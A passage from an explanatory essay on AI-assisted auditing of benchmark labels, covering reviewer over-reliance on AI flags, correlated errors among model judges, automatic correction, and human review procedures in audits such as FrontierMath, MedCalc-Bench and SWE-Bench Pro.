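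Agarwaal and colleagues could not tell how many of the extra marks were correct, but a rough calculation suggests that many were. In a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing any flags, the AI flagged 26 of 29 defective scenes and 30 of 91 sound ones. In the main review, it flagged 70% of all scenes. If it caught defects and raised false flags at the same rates there, about 65% of the scenes were defective, which is much closer to 58% than to 26%. The rates may well have been different, so some of the extra marks could still come from misplaced trust. But flags can also have a large effect on reviewers because people miss many defects without them.

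The most relevant evidence on dataset labels comes from *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), in which experts judged 153 text-to-SQL test items without seeing any model's output. The published agreement figures imply that the experts found defects in 40 of the 73 reference queries that an AI audit had flagged, a precision of about 55%, and in 11 of the 80 that it had not flagged.

The experts confirmed 91% of the flags that two AI passes both raised without marking them as borderline. They confirmed only 28% of those on which the two passes agreed less firmly, and 1 of the 10 that came from a later AI adjudication alone. Weak flags like these are most likely to mislead a reviewer who reads a confident explanation first. The AI still had some influence on the experts, because their instructions illustrated types of defect that its audit had found. No second group reviewed the same flags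 with the AI's reasons, so the study doesn't measure the effect of showing those reasons.

### Explanations that help and explanations that mislead

Audits usually attach a reason to each flag so that experts can check it, but explanations can also make people too trusting. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of people checking facts in AI output, people relied too much on an assistant that showed its explanation, confidence and verdict. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence.

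*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared similar forms of help for people checking AI answers against documents. People given a language model's explanation accepted more answers and trusted the AI more than those who had only the document. People given a selection of relevant passages accepted fewer answers and showed signs of having become too sceptical. Replacing the explanation with passages may therefore make people too sceptical instead of too trusting.

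According to research that Liu and Gao summarise, explanations reduce over-reliance on AI when checking its output is easier than doing the task alone. Some of the reasons SAR-Agent gives on BIRD are easy to check, such as its counts of French cards, but a claim that a question is ambiguous is not. A false flag on a K-12 label would be more deceptive, because the agent's queries would return real numbers that seem to support a wrong definition. The reviewer would have to check what the term means instead of the arithmetic.

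*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) proposed giving people arguments both for and against a claim. A flag could likewise include the best argument for keeping the label. In the K-12 example, the reviewer would then at least read that the term normally includes kindergarten.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to Liu and Gao's summary. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), the closest experiment to a test with deliberately wrong flags, used this order. It had 12 people with teaching experience score 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy. In a second round, they saw an AI's score and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could change their own score. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two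 points away, and 26 of these planted errors were valid for analysis. The researchers warned the raters that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors.

The raters disagreed with 44% of the AI's scores that contained planted errors and 10% of its sound scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and only 55% of the four-point errors, the largest possible on that scale.

Raters who did not object to the AI's score usually did not follow it either. Across the planted items, raters changed only 21% of their own scores, and about one in six of those changes (roughly 11 of 312 scores) moved towards the planted error. Recording their own scores first may have protected them, but no group saw the AI's score first, so the experiment can't show how much the order helped. The experiment also excluded planted errors that needed outside knowledge to detect, and false flags in an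 audit may be of that kind.

The drawback of deciding first is that people may also stick to their own mistakes. One video on cell division said that DNA is copied at a later stage than it really is. All 12 raters accepted this as essentially correct in the first round, while the AI spotted the error. A reviewer who is reluctant to change a wrong answer would reject a correct flag.

Deciding first also takes more time. In the study of advertisements, a typical review took 2.9 minutes without flags and 4.1 minutes with them, so reviewing both ways could take about 7 minutes. To decide on a BIRD label first, a reviewer might have to repeat most of the agent's investigation. People may also not sustain the effort. One reviewer who worked without flags marked the product as wrong in 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements and 12% in the last 20, while the typical time per advertisement fell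 from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. When the flags were visible, the same reviewer's rate had stayed roughly level.

Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In the X-ray study, students' diagnoses before they saw the AI's matched the dataset's labels 60.4% of the time, the same as in the session without AI. Deciding first does create a record of what the reviewer thought independently, so every later change of mind is visible.

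### When reviewers stop believing the flags

The opposite of over-reliance is disuse, in which people ignore a tool that could help them. Liu and Gao name false alarms as a frequent cause. For example, software developers cite false alarms as a main reason for not using static analysers, which are programs that search code for possible faults.

The cleaner dataset in the earlier calculation, which had 43 true flags and 186 false ones, shows how this could happen in an audit. If the flags arrive in random order, the first ten have about a one-in-eight chance of all being false. A reviewer who has seen those ten has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. Dismissing every flag unread would be right 81% of the time, but it would leave all 43 errors in the dataset.

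Reviewers can lose trust in one kind of flag while still accepting another. In the study of advertisements, they rejected 153 of 187 flags about pronunciation but accepted 75% of those about the product. Among the product flags, they were most willing to accept reports of garbled text, which are easy to confirm by looking. Most of the pronunciation rejections were probably justified, since only 28 of 90 flagged lines had been mispronounced in a blind test on recordings from an older speech system. But nobody independently checked the 153 rejected flags, so the number of real errors among them is unknown.

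### Problems that nobody flagged

Problems that the AI misses are harder to notice because there is no flag to review. Agarwaal and colleagues looked at scenes that several people had checked. Of the 29 product problems that the AI had not flagged, 26 were marked by only one reviewer, compared with 30 of the 260 it had flagged. The flags may have drawn attention away from everything else, but the unflagged problems may also have been subtler, or some of the lone reviewers may have been wrong.

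Reviewers who skip whatever the AI passes will miss every problem the AI missed. In that study, reviewers answered a question about the script of every advertisement, even when the AI had found no fault with it. They reported script problems in 88 reviews, and the AI had flagged nothing in 60 of these.

A correct flag could also cause a reviewer to miss other errors. If a BIRD item has a wrong query and a misleading note, and the flag covers only the query, the reviewer may fix the query and leave the note uncorrected. Many of the faulty BIRD items had more than one kind of error, so this could happen often, though nobody has measured it.

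Help from a model can also make people miss dangers. Shi and colleagues found that unaided panels correctly judged 89.7% of a set of unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for panels given Sonnet's answers and 84.9% for those given Gemini's subtasks, though both kinds of help made people better at recognising safe plans.

Liu and Gao's experiment suggests that a false assurance can do more harm than a false alarm, although it tested language models rather than people. The models looked for security flaws in code using notes from an analysis tool, some of which the researchers had falsified. Notes that wrongly reported a safety check lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that wrongly reported a missing check never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. If people react the same way, an agent's wrong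 verdict that a label is fine would be more dangerous than a false flag, because it gives them no reason to look at the label again.

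## What happens when flags change labels without a human decision

Reviewers are slow and still accept some false flags, so an auditor might let the agent change the labels itself. This may be the only realistic option for very large datasets. AlleNoise, an online shopping dataset, has more than 500,000 product titles, and about 15% are assigned to the wrong category. That is roughly 75,000 errors, far more than a company would normally pay experts to examine.

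Automatic correction doesn't have to be perfect. It only has to fix more labels than it breaks. If the flags have precision p, and the agent's replacement is right for a share q of the true flags, the dataset improves when

pq > 1 − p.

If every flag that SAR-Agent raised on BIRD had changed its label, and every replacement for a wrong label had been right, the number of wrong labels would have fallen from 263 to 81 without any expert time. But on the invented dataset with only 50 errors, the agent's 186 false flags would have raised the number to 193.

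### A council that had the answers

In *Adjudicator*, Google researchers You and Paul (2025) report a system that seems to avoid this problem. They tested it on 1,000 AlleNoise titles, half with correct labels and half with wrong ones.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Council of three agents | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Council with a knowledge graph | 1.00 | 0.98 |

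The three agents are copies of one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with different instructions. The Policy Expert checks whether the title fits the category, the Pattern Detector looks for improbable pairings, and the Data Analyst relies on the knowledge graph, a map of the shop's category tree. Their votes have weights of 1, 0.5 and 2, respectively, and the system flags a label when the votes against it total at least 2. The Policy Expert and the Pattern Detector together reach only 1.5, so they can't flag a label without the Data Analyst.

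The Data Analyst receives from the graph the distance between two categories, counted in steps up the tree from each to the nearest category that contains both. In the published code, those two categories are the label and the correct category from the answer key. The Data Analyst also receives the correct category itself. Its instructions are to vote against any label with a distance above zero, and that vote is enough to flag the label.

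With the graph, Adjudicator mostly compares each label with the right answer. A one-line program that made this comparison would have flagged 485 of the 500 errors and no correct labels. In the other 15 errors, the label had the right final category in the wrong branch of the tree, such as mugs under gadgets instead of tableware. The distance was zero for these, so the agents had to use their own judgement, and they caught 3.

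You and Paul describe the result as an upper bound and attribute it to the tidy category tree. But a tidy tree would not be enough in a real audit, because measuring the distance requires the correct category, which nobody knows yet.

The council without the graph is a better guide, since none of its agents saw the correct category. Its precision and recall on the balanced set imply that it flagged about 8% of the correct labels. Among 1,000 ordinary AlleNoise titles, 150 of them with wrong labels, it would raise about 68 true flags and 68 false ones. Even if every replacement for a wrong label were right, automatic correction would make about one correct label wrong for each wrong label it fixed. The single model would increase the number of wrong labels from 150 to about 260. A balanced test set would also overstate the precision of current models, though they are much stronger than Gemini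 2.0 Flash.

A knowledge graph can still help when it holds facts that are available before anyone knows the answer. You and Paul also tried the council on a simulated bug report about crashes when a filename contains special characters. A reviewer had closed the report after testing a file called "photo.jpg". The agents received the developer's appeal and the reviewer's record of overturned decisions, and all three voted that closing the report was a mistake. This is a fair use of context, but one simulated dispute is weak evidence of how often the agents would be right.

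### Votes and shared errors

Voting among several agents, or several runs of one agent, cancels out mistakes only if the voters make different ones. Suppose an auditor runs an agent five times and changes a label if at least four runs flag it. Each run wrongly flags a correct label with probability 0.2. If the runs err independently, the chance that at least four of them do so is

5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0067, or 0.7%.

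If all five runs fail on the same items, the chance of breaking a correct label is 20%, the same as for one run. At that rate, the flags would break 180 of 900 correct labels instead of 6.

Runs of a real agent share some errors and make others independently. Suppose every run wrongly flags the same 10% of the correct labels, and the runs err independently on the rest, often enough that each run wrongly flags 20% of the correct labels overall. The vote then changes just over 10% of the correct labels to wrong ones. It removes nearly all the independent errors but none of the shared ones, and the auditor sees a unanimous vote for changing every label in the shared group.

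Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far language models share errors when they judge which of two answers is better. They calculated the correlation between models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always err on the same items. For n models with an average correlation of ρ, the votes carry about as much information as

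n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the value of nine judges from seven model families at about two independent votes, and no way of weighting the votes could recover a third.

Stronger models don't solve the problem. In one test, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, each judged 91–93% of the pairs correctly. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By the formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

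Some of this overlap may come from wrong reference answers. When a reference is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong, which looks like a shared mistake. If 4% of the references were wrong, two models that scored 92% and made independent mistakes would still show a correlation of about 0.43. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the references at random, the correlation among the ten small judges rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. Small models make so many mistakes of their own that a few bad references have little effect, but the strong models' figure would be more sensitive to them.

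Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent but doesn't necessarily make their vote more accurate. A panel of six strong and five small models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. An auditor may reasonably prefer the three, as long as their agreement isn't treated as three independent confirmations.

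### Correcting only where a model disagrees

Shared errors also bias the scores on a corrected test. Auditors usually look for label errors where a model's answer differs from the label and was marked wrong, so they miss the wrong labels that match the model's answer and raise its score. Suppose a test of 1,000 items has 100 wrong labels. The model correctly answers 780 of the 900 correctly labeled items. Of the other 100, it answers 70 correctly, repeats the label's mistake on 20 and gives a different wrong answer on 10.

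The model scores 780 + 20 points, or 80.0%, on the original test. Its true score is 780 + 70, or 85.0%. Its answers differ from the label on 200 items, of which 80 have wrong labels and 120 are false flags. The next table shows what happens if the auditor reviews only those 200.

| How labels change | Wrong labels left | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 100 | 80.0% |
| Every wrong label corrected | 0 | 85.0% |
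| Experts decide every disagreement correctly | 20 | 87.0% |
| Experts also accept 12 of the 120 false flags | 32 | 88.2% |
| The model's answer replaces the label every time | 150 | 100.0% |

Even if the experts make no mistakes, the model's score is two points too high, because nobody reviewed the 20 items where the model gave the same wrong answer as the label. Each false flag the experts accept gives the model credit for one more wrong answer. If correction is fully automatic, every label ends up matching the model's answer, and the test has 50% more errors than it had at the start.

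Other models' scores don't rise in the same way. Suppose another model also has a true score of 85% but answers those 20 items correctly. After the perfect experts finish, that model scores 83% and the auditing model scores 87%, although the two are equally good.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 100 research-level mathematics questions written by 49 mathematicians. A question could enter the test only if at most three of five models gave its author's answer, so a question with a wrong answer could easily pass. An AI review of the whole collection then flagged 16 possible problems. The organisers took these to the questions' authors, which led to 12 revisions, mostly minor, and 3 removals.

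As stronger models attempted the questions, the authors corrected four more answers. Three of the new answers matched GPT-5.5 Pro's, but the fourth did not. On that question, a rule that adopted the model's answer would have replaced one wrong answer with another and marked GPT-5.5 Pro correct.

After the third round of attempts, the authors rechecked only the questions that no model had solved. If a model had reproduced an author's mistake, the question would have counted as solved and not been rechecked. This is probably rare here, because the organisers required answers that were hard to guess, so a model would have to make the same mistake in a long derivation. A model could match a wrong label much more easily on a four-option multiple-choice exam.

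### A second model in place of the expert

A cheaper safeguard than an expert is a second model that reviews the first one's flags. If each model wrongly flags 20% of correct labels and their errors are independent, both will flag only 4%. With an error correlation of 0.56, as among the three strong judges, the share is

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.56 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.13, or 13%.

The second model would then confirm about two-thirds of the first one's false flags, even if it judged every label without seeing them.

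If it does see them, it may defer to them. In an extreme case of deference to existing labels, You and Paul found that precision and recall were both zero when they gave their agents neutral instructions. They attributed this to the model's tendency to agree, and had to rewrite the prompts to make the agents sceptical.

In Liu and Gao's code-auditing experiment, false assurances misled models more than false warnings did. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false warnings and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually identify a false assurance but often didn't check for one unless asked. It also rejected 45% of the true warnings, and a reviewing model that did the same would discard many correct flags.

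A flag in a label audit marks the old label as suspect, but a flag with a proposed replacement also presents the new label as correct. If the labels are SQL queries, a second model might check the old query carefully and accept the new one with little scrutiny.

Telling the model to be careful didn't reliably help. Liu and Gao rewrote the assurances as claims to verify, which raised the model's accuracy on vulnerable code from 64% to 82%, but on new code only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. It worked better to check every claim in a separate call and then show the auditing model which ones were false. On another set of unseen code, this raised accuracy on vulnerable functions with false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, which could also be chance. The experiment tested no models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so the effect may be smaller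 or larger in those.

### The FrontierMath audit

The audit of FrontierMath shows how many errors AI agents can find when people are expected to review their flags before the labels change. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Many take a specialist hours or days to solve. Expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed the problems, and a program checks the answers.

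Early estimates of the error rate were low. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (Epoch AI, 2025) reported that by October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. Epoch AI gave 7% as its estimate at release and used 10% as a cautious figure.

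On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid, but promised "a thorough human review" before it released corrected scores. The new version came out on June 12. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives these counts, where Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

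| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems left | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 problems, or 42%, about eight times the share that second reviews in 2024 had suggested. The test had changed since 2024, and Epoch AI may have applied a stricter standard in 2026, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a gap this large suggests that expert reviewers had missed most of the errors in the problems they read. This is good evidence for using AI flags, whether a human or an AI makes the final decision.

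The errors had also made the test look harder than it was. In October 2025, Epoch AI counted 165 of 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 that some model had solved at least once, and estimated that this share would level off below 70% with more attempts. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that models of that time probably could not solve about 20% of the problems. Since 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers turned out to need correction or removal, many of the problems that seemed too hard may have been wrong.

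*AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that a research system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 23 of the 48 private problems in the old version of Tier 4. Epoch AI later corrected or removed 19 Tier 4 problems. If all 19 were among the 25 that the system failed, only 6 of its failures were on sound problems. The true number is probably higher, since the system may have solved some of the faulty problems, and some may have been among the two public ones.

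Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores on the new version are higher "across the board". Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Before the correction, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* had listed 52.4% and 39.6% for GPT-5.5 Pro. Part of that gap comes from comparing a newer model with an older one, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the correction. Models' rankings stayed similar, unlike on BIRD, perhaps because the faulty problems had lowered most strong models' scores by about the same amount.

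Higher scores alone don't show that the corrections were right, because one-sided correction and accepted false flags also raise scores. Judging the corrections requires knowing what the human reviewers checked. Epoch AI announced a human review, and a corrected set followed a month later. Its notice, changelog and newsletter omit how many flags the reviewers rejected and whether reviewers worked out their own answers before reading the AI's reasons, so the precision of the flags is unknown.

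Recall is also unknown. The AI had flagged a third of the 350 problems, about 117, by May 11, so at least 30 of the 147 faulty problems were not among them. Reviewers may have found those by hand, or the AI may have flagged them later. Epoch AI did not say in its announcements whether anyone reread the unflagged problems. If nobody did, any mistake that the auditing model shared with a problem's author is still in the corrected set.

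## Review procedures that leave the final decision to people

Epoch AI held back its corrected FrontierMath scores until people had reviewed the flags, but published little about the review process. Audits of a medical test and a coding test describe human review in more detail. In both, agents searched for suspect labels. Separately from the agents' own review, experts judged most of the items they were given before seeing the agents' conclusions, or without seeing them at all.

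### Physicians recompute disputed medical scores

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can calculate one of 55 medical scores from a patient's notes. Its creators made the labels by having GPT-4, a leading model at the time, extract the relevant values from the notes, then using scripts to calculate the scores. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) audited the 1,047 labels in the test set.

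One item asks for the albumin-corrected anion gap, a measure of acid in the blood that is adjusted for the protein albumin. The label is −2.75, but nobody can calculate the score from the notes because they contain no albumin reading. GPT-4 had entered the patient's haemoglobin, 17.1 g/dL, as albumin, and no patient could have that much albumin. The standard formula subtracts chloride and bicarbonate from sodium, which gives 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, and adds a correction of 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −32.75. The total is −2.75, so the arithmetic is right and the error is in the albumin value.

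The audit started with agents that checked the existing labels. Each agent was a copy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search and received the notes, the question, the label and the values behind it. Ye and colleagues ran the check five times per label and flagged the label if the agents judged it wrong at least four times. They flagged 279 labels, or 26.6% of the total. A physician on the team reviewed seven flags and agreed with all of them, but this is weak support because the physician chose the cases and read the agents' reasons before judging the labels.

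A separate set of agents, also running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then recalculated every score using only the notes and the question. They could look up the scoring rule, run code, or report that the notes were insufficient. An answer counted if four of five runs agreed on it, or if three agreed and another came very close. The agents settled on an answer for 887 items and reached no agreement on the other 160. Their answer differed from the label by more than 5% on 220 items, and on another 66 they reported that the score could not be calculated. These 286 disputed labels make up 27.3% of the test set.

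Ye and colleagues treat the two similar rates as a sanity check. Hiding the label from the second set of agents prevents it from swaying them. But if Gemini misunderstands a scoring rule, the mistake can affect both counts. Similar totals also don't show that both steps picked out the same items.

Finally, Ye and colleagues ranked the disputed scores by the size of the disagreement, with the "cannot be calculated" cases at the top, and drew 50 from the list. Three physicians on the team recomputed these scores, with each score going to one physician who knew the subject. In most cases, the physician saw only the notes and the question. The physicians' answers matched the agents' in 37 cases (74%) and the original labels in 10 (20%).

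If the physicians were right, automatically replacing all 50 labels would have cut the number of wrong ones from 40 to 13. That is a large improvement, but about a quarter of the new labels would still be wrong, and users would have more reason to trust them. The matching was also fairly generous, since a whole-number score below 20 counted as a match if it was within one point of the physician's.

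The percentages apply only to the kind of case that Ye and colleagues selected. Physicians might agree with the original labels more often where the disagreement is smaller. No physician recomputed any of the other 761 items, which include the 160 that the agents couldn't settle. Because only one physician recomputed each case, there is also no way to tell how many of the 13 mismatches were the physician's own mistakes.

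The physicians' reviews also led to changes in labels they hadn't read. Where an agent's answer differed from the physician's, Ye and colleagues checked the agent's reasoning for a systematic mistake, such as a misread scoring rule, and revised other labels for the same score accordingly. This makes good use of an expert's time, but a physician's mistake would spread to other labels in the same way.

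### Training on the old and the new labels

Ye and colleagues also measured how the labels affect training. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 4,593 MedCalc-Bench training items by reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward for each right answer. One copy earned rewards for matching the original labels and the other for matching the agents' new labels, with everything else the same. Before training, both scored 28% on the 50 cases that physicians had recomputed. Late in training, the copy with the new labels averaged 51.9% and the other 38.4%.

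The gap was 8.7 points on the 887 test items with a new label, most of which no physician had checked, and about 1 point on three other medical tests. The 50 cases show the largest gap because they came from the biggest disagreements. The published interval for the gap on them, 10.6 to 16.6 points, is much too narrow for so few cases and seems to reflect only the variation between saved versions of each model.

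Part of the gap may come from a single skill, reporting that a score cannot be calculated. The copy trained on the original labels was never rewarded for this, because those labels always give an answer. Such cases were at the top of the list from which the 50 came.

The new training labels came directly from the agents, so the experiment is good evidence that imperfect agent labels can be much better than bad original ones, but it doesn't measure how much human review would add.

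### Five engineers for each flagged task

SWE-Bench Pro tests whether a model can change existing software. The model writes code from a description of the change, and the code must pass hidden tests taken from the original project. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks.

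OpenAI then had those 286 tasks reviewed in two ways at the same time. In one review, agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a real gap in the description from one that a competent programmer could fill by reading nearby files. A researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision, marking 200 tasks as broken.

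In the other review, five software engineers judged each task. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they read the automated analysis. They then chose the type of problem and its severity, and sent disagreements and doubtful cases for further review. This process marked 249 tasks as broken. In one broken task, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions specify a single space but the hidden test requires two.

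OpenAI also reports that the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases. This figure is about the type of problem, which could be tests that are too strict, descriptions that leave out requirements, tests that check too little, or misleading descriptions. The Decoder presents it as the share of cases in which the two sides agreed, but two reviewers can agree that a task is broken and still choose different categories.

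Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI has not published its verdict on each task. Outsiders therefore can't count how often the reviews agreed that a task was broken, but the totals set limits. Between 163 (200 + 249 − 286) and 200 tasks were marked as broken in both reviews. Including tasks marked as broken in neither, the reviews agreed on 163 to 237 of the 286 tasks, or 57% to 83%.

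It is also unclear how five opinions were combined into one verdict. OpenAI states that "not broken" was not the most common human label for any flagged task, yet 37 of the flagged tasks are not among the engineers' 249. Those 37 may have had problems too mild to count, or the engineers may have disagreed about them.

The larger uncertainty is in the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. OpenAI's figures of 27.4% and 34.1% are shares of all 731 tasks, which is accurate only if every unflagged task is sound, and neither review covered those tasks. If 10% of them were broken, the engineers' total would rise from 249 to about 294, or 40% of the test. OpenAI's overall estimate of about 30% is therefore probably too low.

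The filter may be especially likely to miss tests that check too little, because it relied partly on records of failed attempts and a lenient test lets an incomplete solution pass. The two reviews also differed most on this problem. The engineers chose it as the main problem for 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

### More reviewers don't guarantee better review

The engineers' part of the audit took at least 1,430 judgements, five for each of 286 tasks. OpenAI had put even more effort into an earlier test, SWE-bench Verified. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems in 2024, and OpenAI kept 500. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a later audit of the 500 examined 138 that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked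 every issue they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 (about 82).

So at least 16% of the problems that passed a triple review were seriously flawed. The later reviewers may have applied a stricter standard, but they also had the important advantage of knowing that a capable model kept failing these problems.

One of the flawed problems asks for a program that reads type hints, which are notes in Python code about the kind of data a variable holds. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so an otherwise correct solution fails if it gives the function another name. The reference solution uses `get_annotation`, so a reviewer who has just read it could easily forget that the model wasn't given the name.

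### What the reviewer sees, and when

That example suggests that reviewers should see the description of a task before its solution. The SWE-Bench Pro engineers eventually had to see the tests and reference solution, because they were judging whether these fit the description. The MedCalc-Bench physicians could work without the label because they were calculating an answer. In both cases, the reviewer can record a judgement before reading the agent's. Experiments suggest that deciding first makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, though it doesn't prevent mistakes they share with the agent.

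For a BIRD item, a reviewer could work through these steps.

1. The reviewer sees the question, the annotators' note and the database, writes down an answer and says how certain it is.
2. The label's query and the agent's query appear in random order, with nothing to show which is which. The reviewer decides whether either is right.
3. The reviewer sees the agent's evidence and reason, along with the best argument for keeping the label.
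4. The reviewer makes a final decision. The earlier answers stay on record.

For the K-12 item, a reviewer who knows the term would write a query that leaves out kindergarten, while one who follows the misleading note would include it and then learn of the problem from the agent's reason in step 3. If the flag were false, the reviewer would at least have a recorded answer to compare with the agent's before changing the label.

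The reviewer doesn't always need every step. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of AI that matches patients to clinical trials, a clinician gave a verdict first and saw the reasoning of a panel of language models only where the panel's verdict differed from the clinician's. In a label audit, the agent's reason for a flag matters most when the reviewer's answer matches the label, because either the flag is false or the reviewer has repeated the error in the label. If the reviewer's answer matches the agent's instead, both have separately contradicted the label, so the reviewer can skim the reason.

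The clinician re-examined only the verdicts that differed from the models', so any mistake that the clinician and the models shared would have stayed hidden. The paper notes that the clinician kept one verdict after reading the models' reasoning, and takes this as a sign that the reasoning didn't force agreement. One case is weak evidence, and with only one clinician, nobody can tell whether a changed verdict was a correction or deference to the models.

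In the study of product advertisements by Agarwaal and colleagues, one reviewer took a median of 3.0 minutes per advertisement with the AI's findings on screen and 2.3 minutes with them hidden. Judging each advertisement first without the findings and then with them would therefore take roughly 5.3 minutes, or 77% longer than using the findings from the start. A real first judgement would probably take longer, because this reviewer had already seen the advertisements before judging them without the findings.

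### Second opinions and escalation

A second reviewer helps only if the two people judge the item separately. Otherwise, the first person's decision becomes another piece of advice that the second may follow. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people judged labels that language models had contradicted in two collections of summaries. They agreed on 88% of cases in one collection and 83% in the other. At those rates, 12 to 17 of every 100 flags would need a third person to settle the disagreement.

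The same study suggests that reviewers have good reason to reject many flags. When GPT contradicted a label but Gemini did not, the reviewers agreed with GPT in only 8% of cases in one collection and 30% in the other.

Giving every flag two reviewers doubles the work. To reduce it, the second reviewer can check only the flags that the first accepted, because those are the ones that change the dataset. If the two disagree, the item goes to a more senior expert. In SAPAR, the correction procedure proposed for text-to-SQL tests, the expert instead sees an item only when the annotator rejects the agent's flag. Checking only accepted flags leaves wrongly rejected ones without a second look, so the auditor should also send a few rejected flags to the second reviewer.

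Breaking a decision into small questions can reduce the time needed for extra opinions. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) describes a project to repair image labels, which were boxes drawn around objects. A box from one annotator took 44 seconds on average. A box that combined three people's simpler markings took 93 seconds, about twice as long rather than three times. A text-to-SQL reviewer could similarly answer "Does this column include kindergarten?" separately from "Is this query right?"

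### Evidence for a change

Reviewers should change a label only on evidence that another expert can check without trusting the agent, such as a query and its result, a textbook passage, or a short derivation. A flag alone shouldn't be enough, no matter how many agents vote for it.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, give a good example from their audit of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. One question concerns a technique for speeding up language models, in which a draft model proposes each word and a target model accepts or rejects it. It asks how often the target accepts if both are the same model. The answer key had a rate below 1, on the grounds that the hardware introduces tiny differences between the two calculations. But the rule for accepting a word w is

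acceptance probability = min(1, P_target(w) / P_draft(w)).

If the models are the same, the two probabilities are equal and the result is exactly 1. An expert can check this correction in a minute, and it also shows where the old answer was wrong.

For flawed but repairable questions, two expert teams separately proposed repairs, and other experts then chose one or combined them. The repairs changed as little as possible and kept the skill each question was meant to test. Models also proposed repairs and checked answers, but Zhai and colleagues treated the models' output as supporting evidence and left the final decision to the experts. This process produced 1,143 revised questions, while 668 passed without changes.

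### When nobody can tell

The remaining 689 questions, 28% of the exam, were marked "uncertain". Each has a note on why the experts couldn't settle it and what kind of specialist might. Without an "uncertain" option, a reviewer who can't decide has to guess, and the dataset records the guess as an expert decision.

An item is undecidable if the reviewers can't establish which answer is right, or whether there is one. The item about albumin is unanswerable but not undecidable, because the reviewers can tell that the notes lack a value the formula needs. Ye and colleagues changed the labels of such items to "N/A", so a model can earn the point by declining to answer.

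Some of the medical scores are hard to settle because the question omits a detail that the answer depends on. One score converts a dose of an opioid such as methadone into an equivalent dose of morphine. Older US guidance multiplies a large daily dose of methadone by 12, while current guidance multiplies it by 4.7, so 100 mg a day converts to either 1,200 mg or 470 mg. Some states' guidelines still seem to follow the older rule. Other questions ask for a score without giving a date, although the notes follow the patient for weeks. An expert could repair these items by adding the missing detail to the question, but choosing one of the answers would hide the ambiguity without resolving it.

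The main score should exclude undecidable items, ideally with a second score that includes them so that users can see the difference. Reviewers may mark items undecidable just because they are tedious. Requiring reviewers to name the fact or document that would settle the question makes this harder, and it saves time for the specialist who looks at the item later.

### Which flags are worth a review

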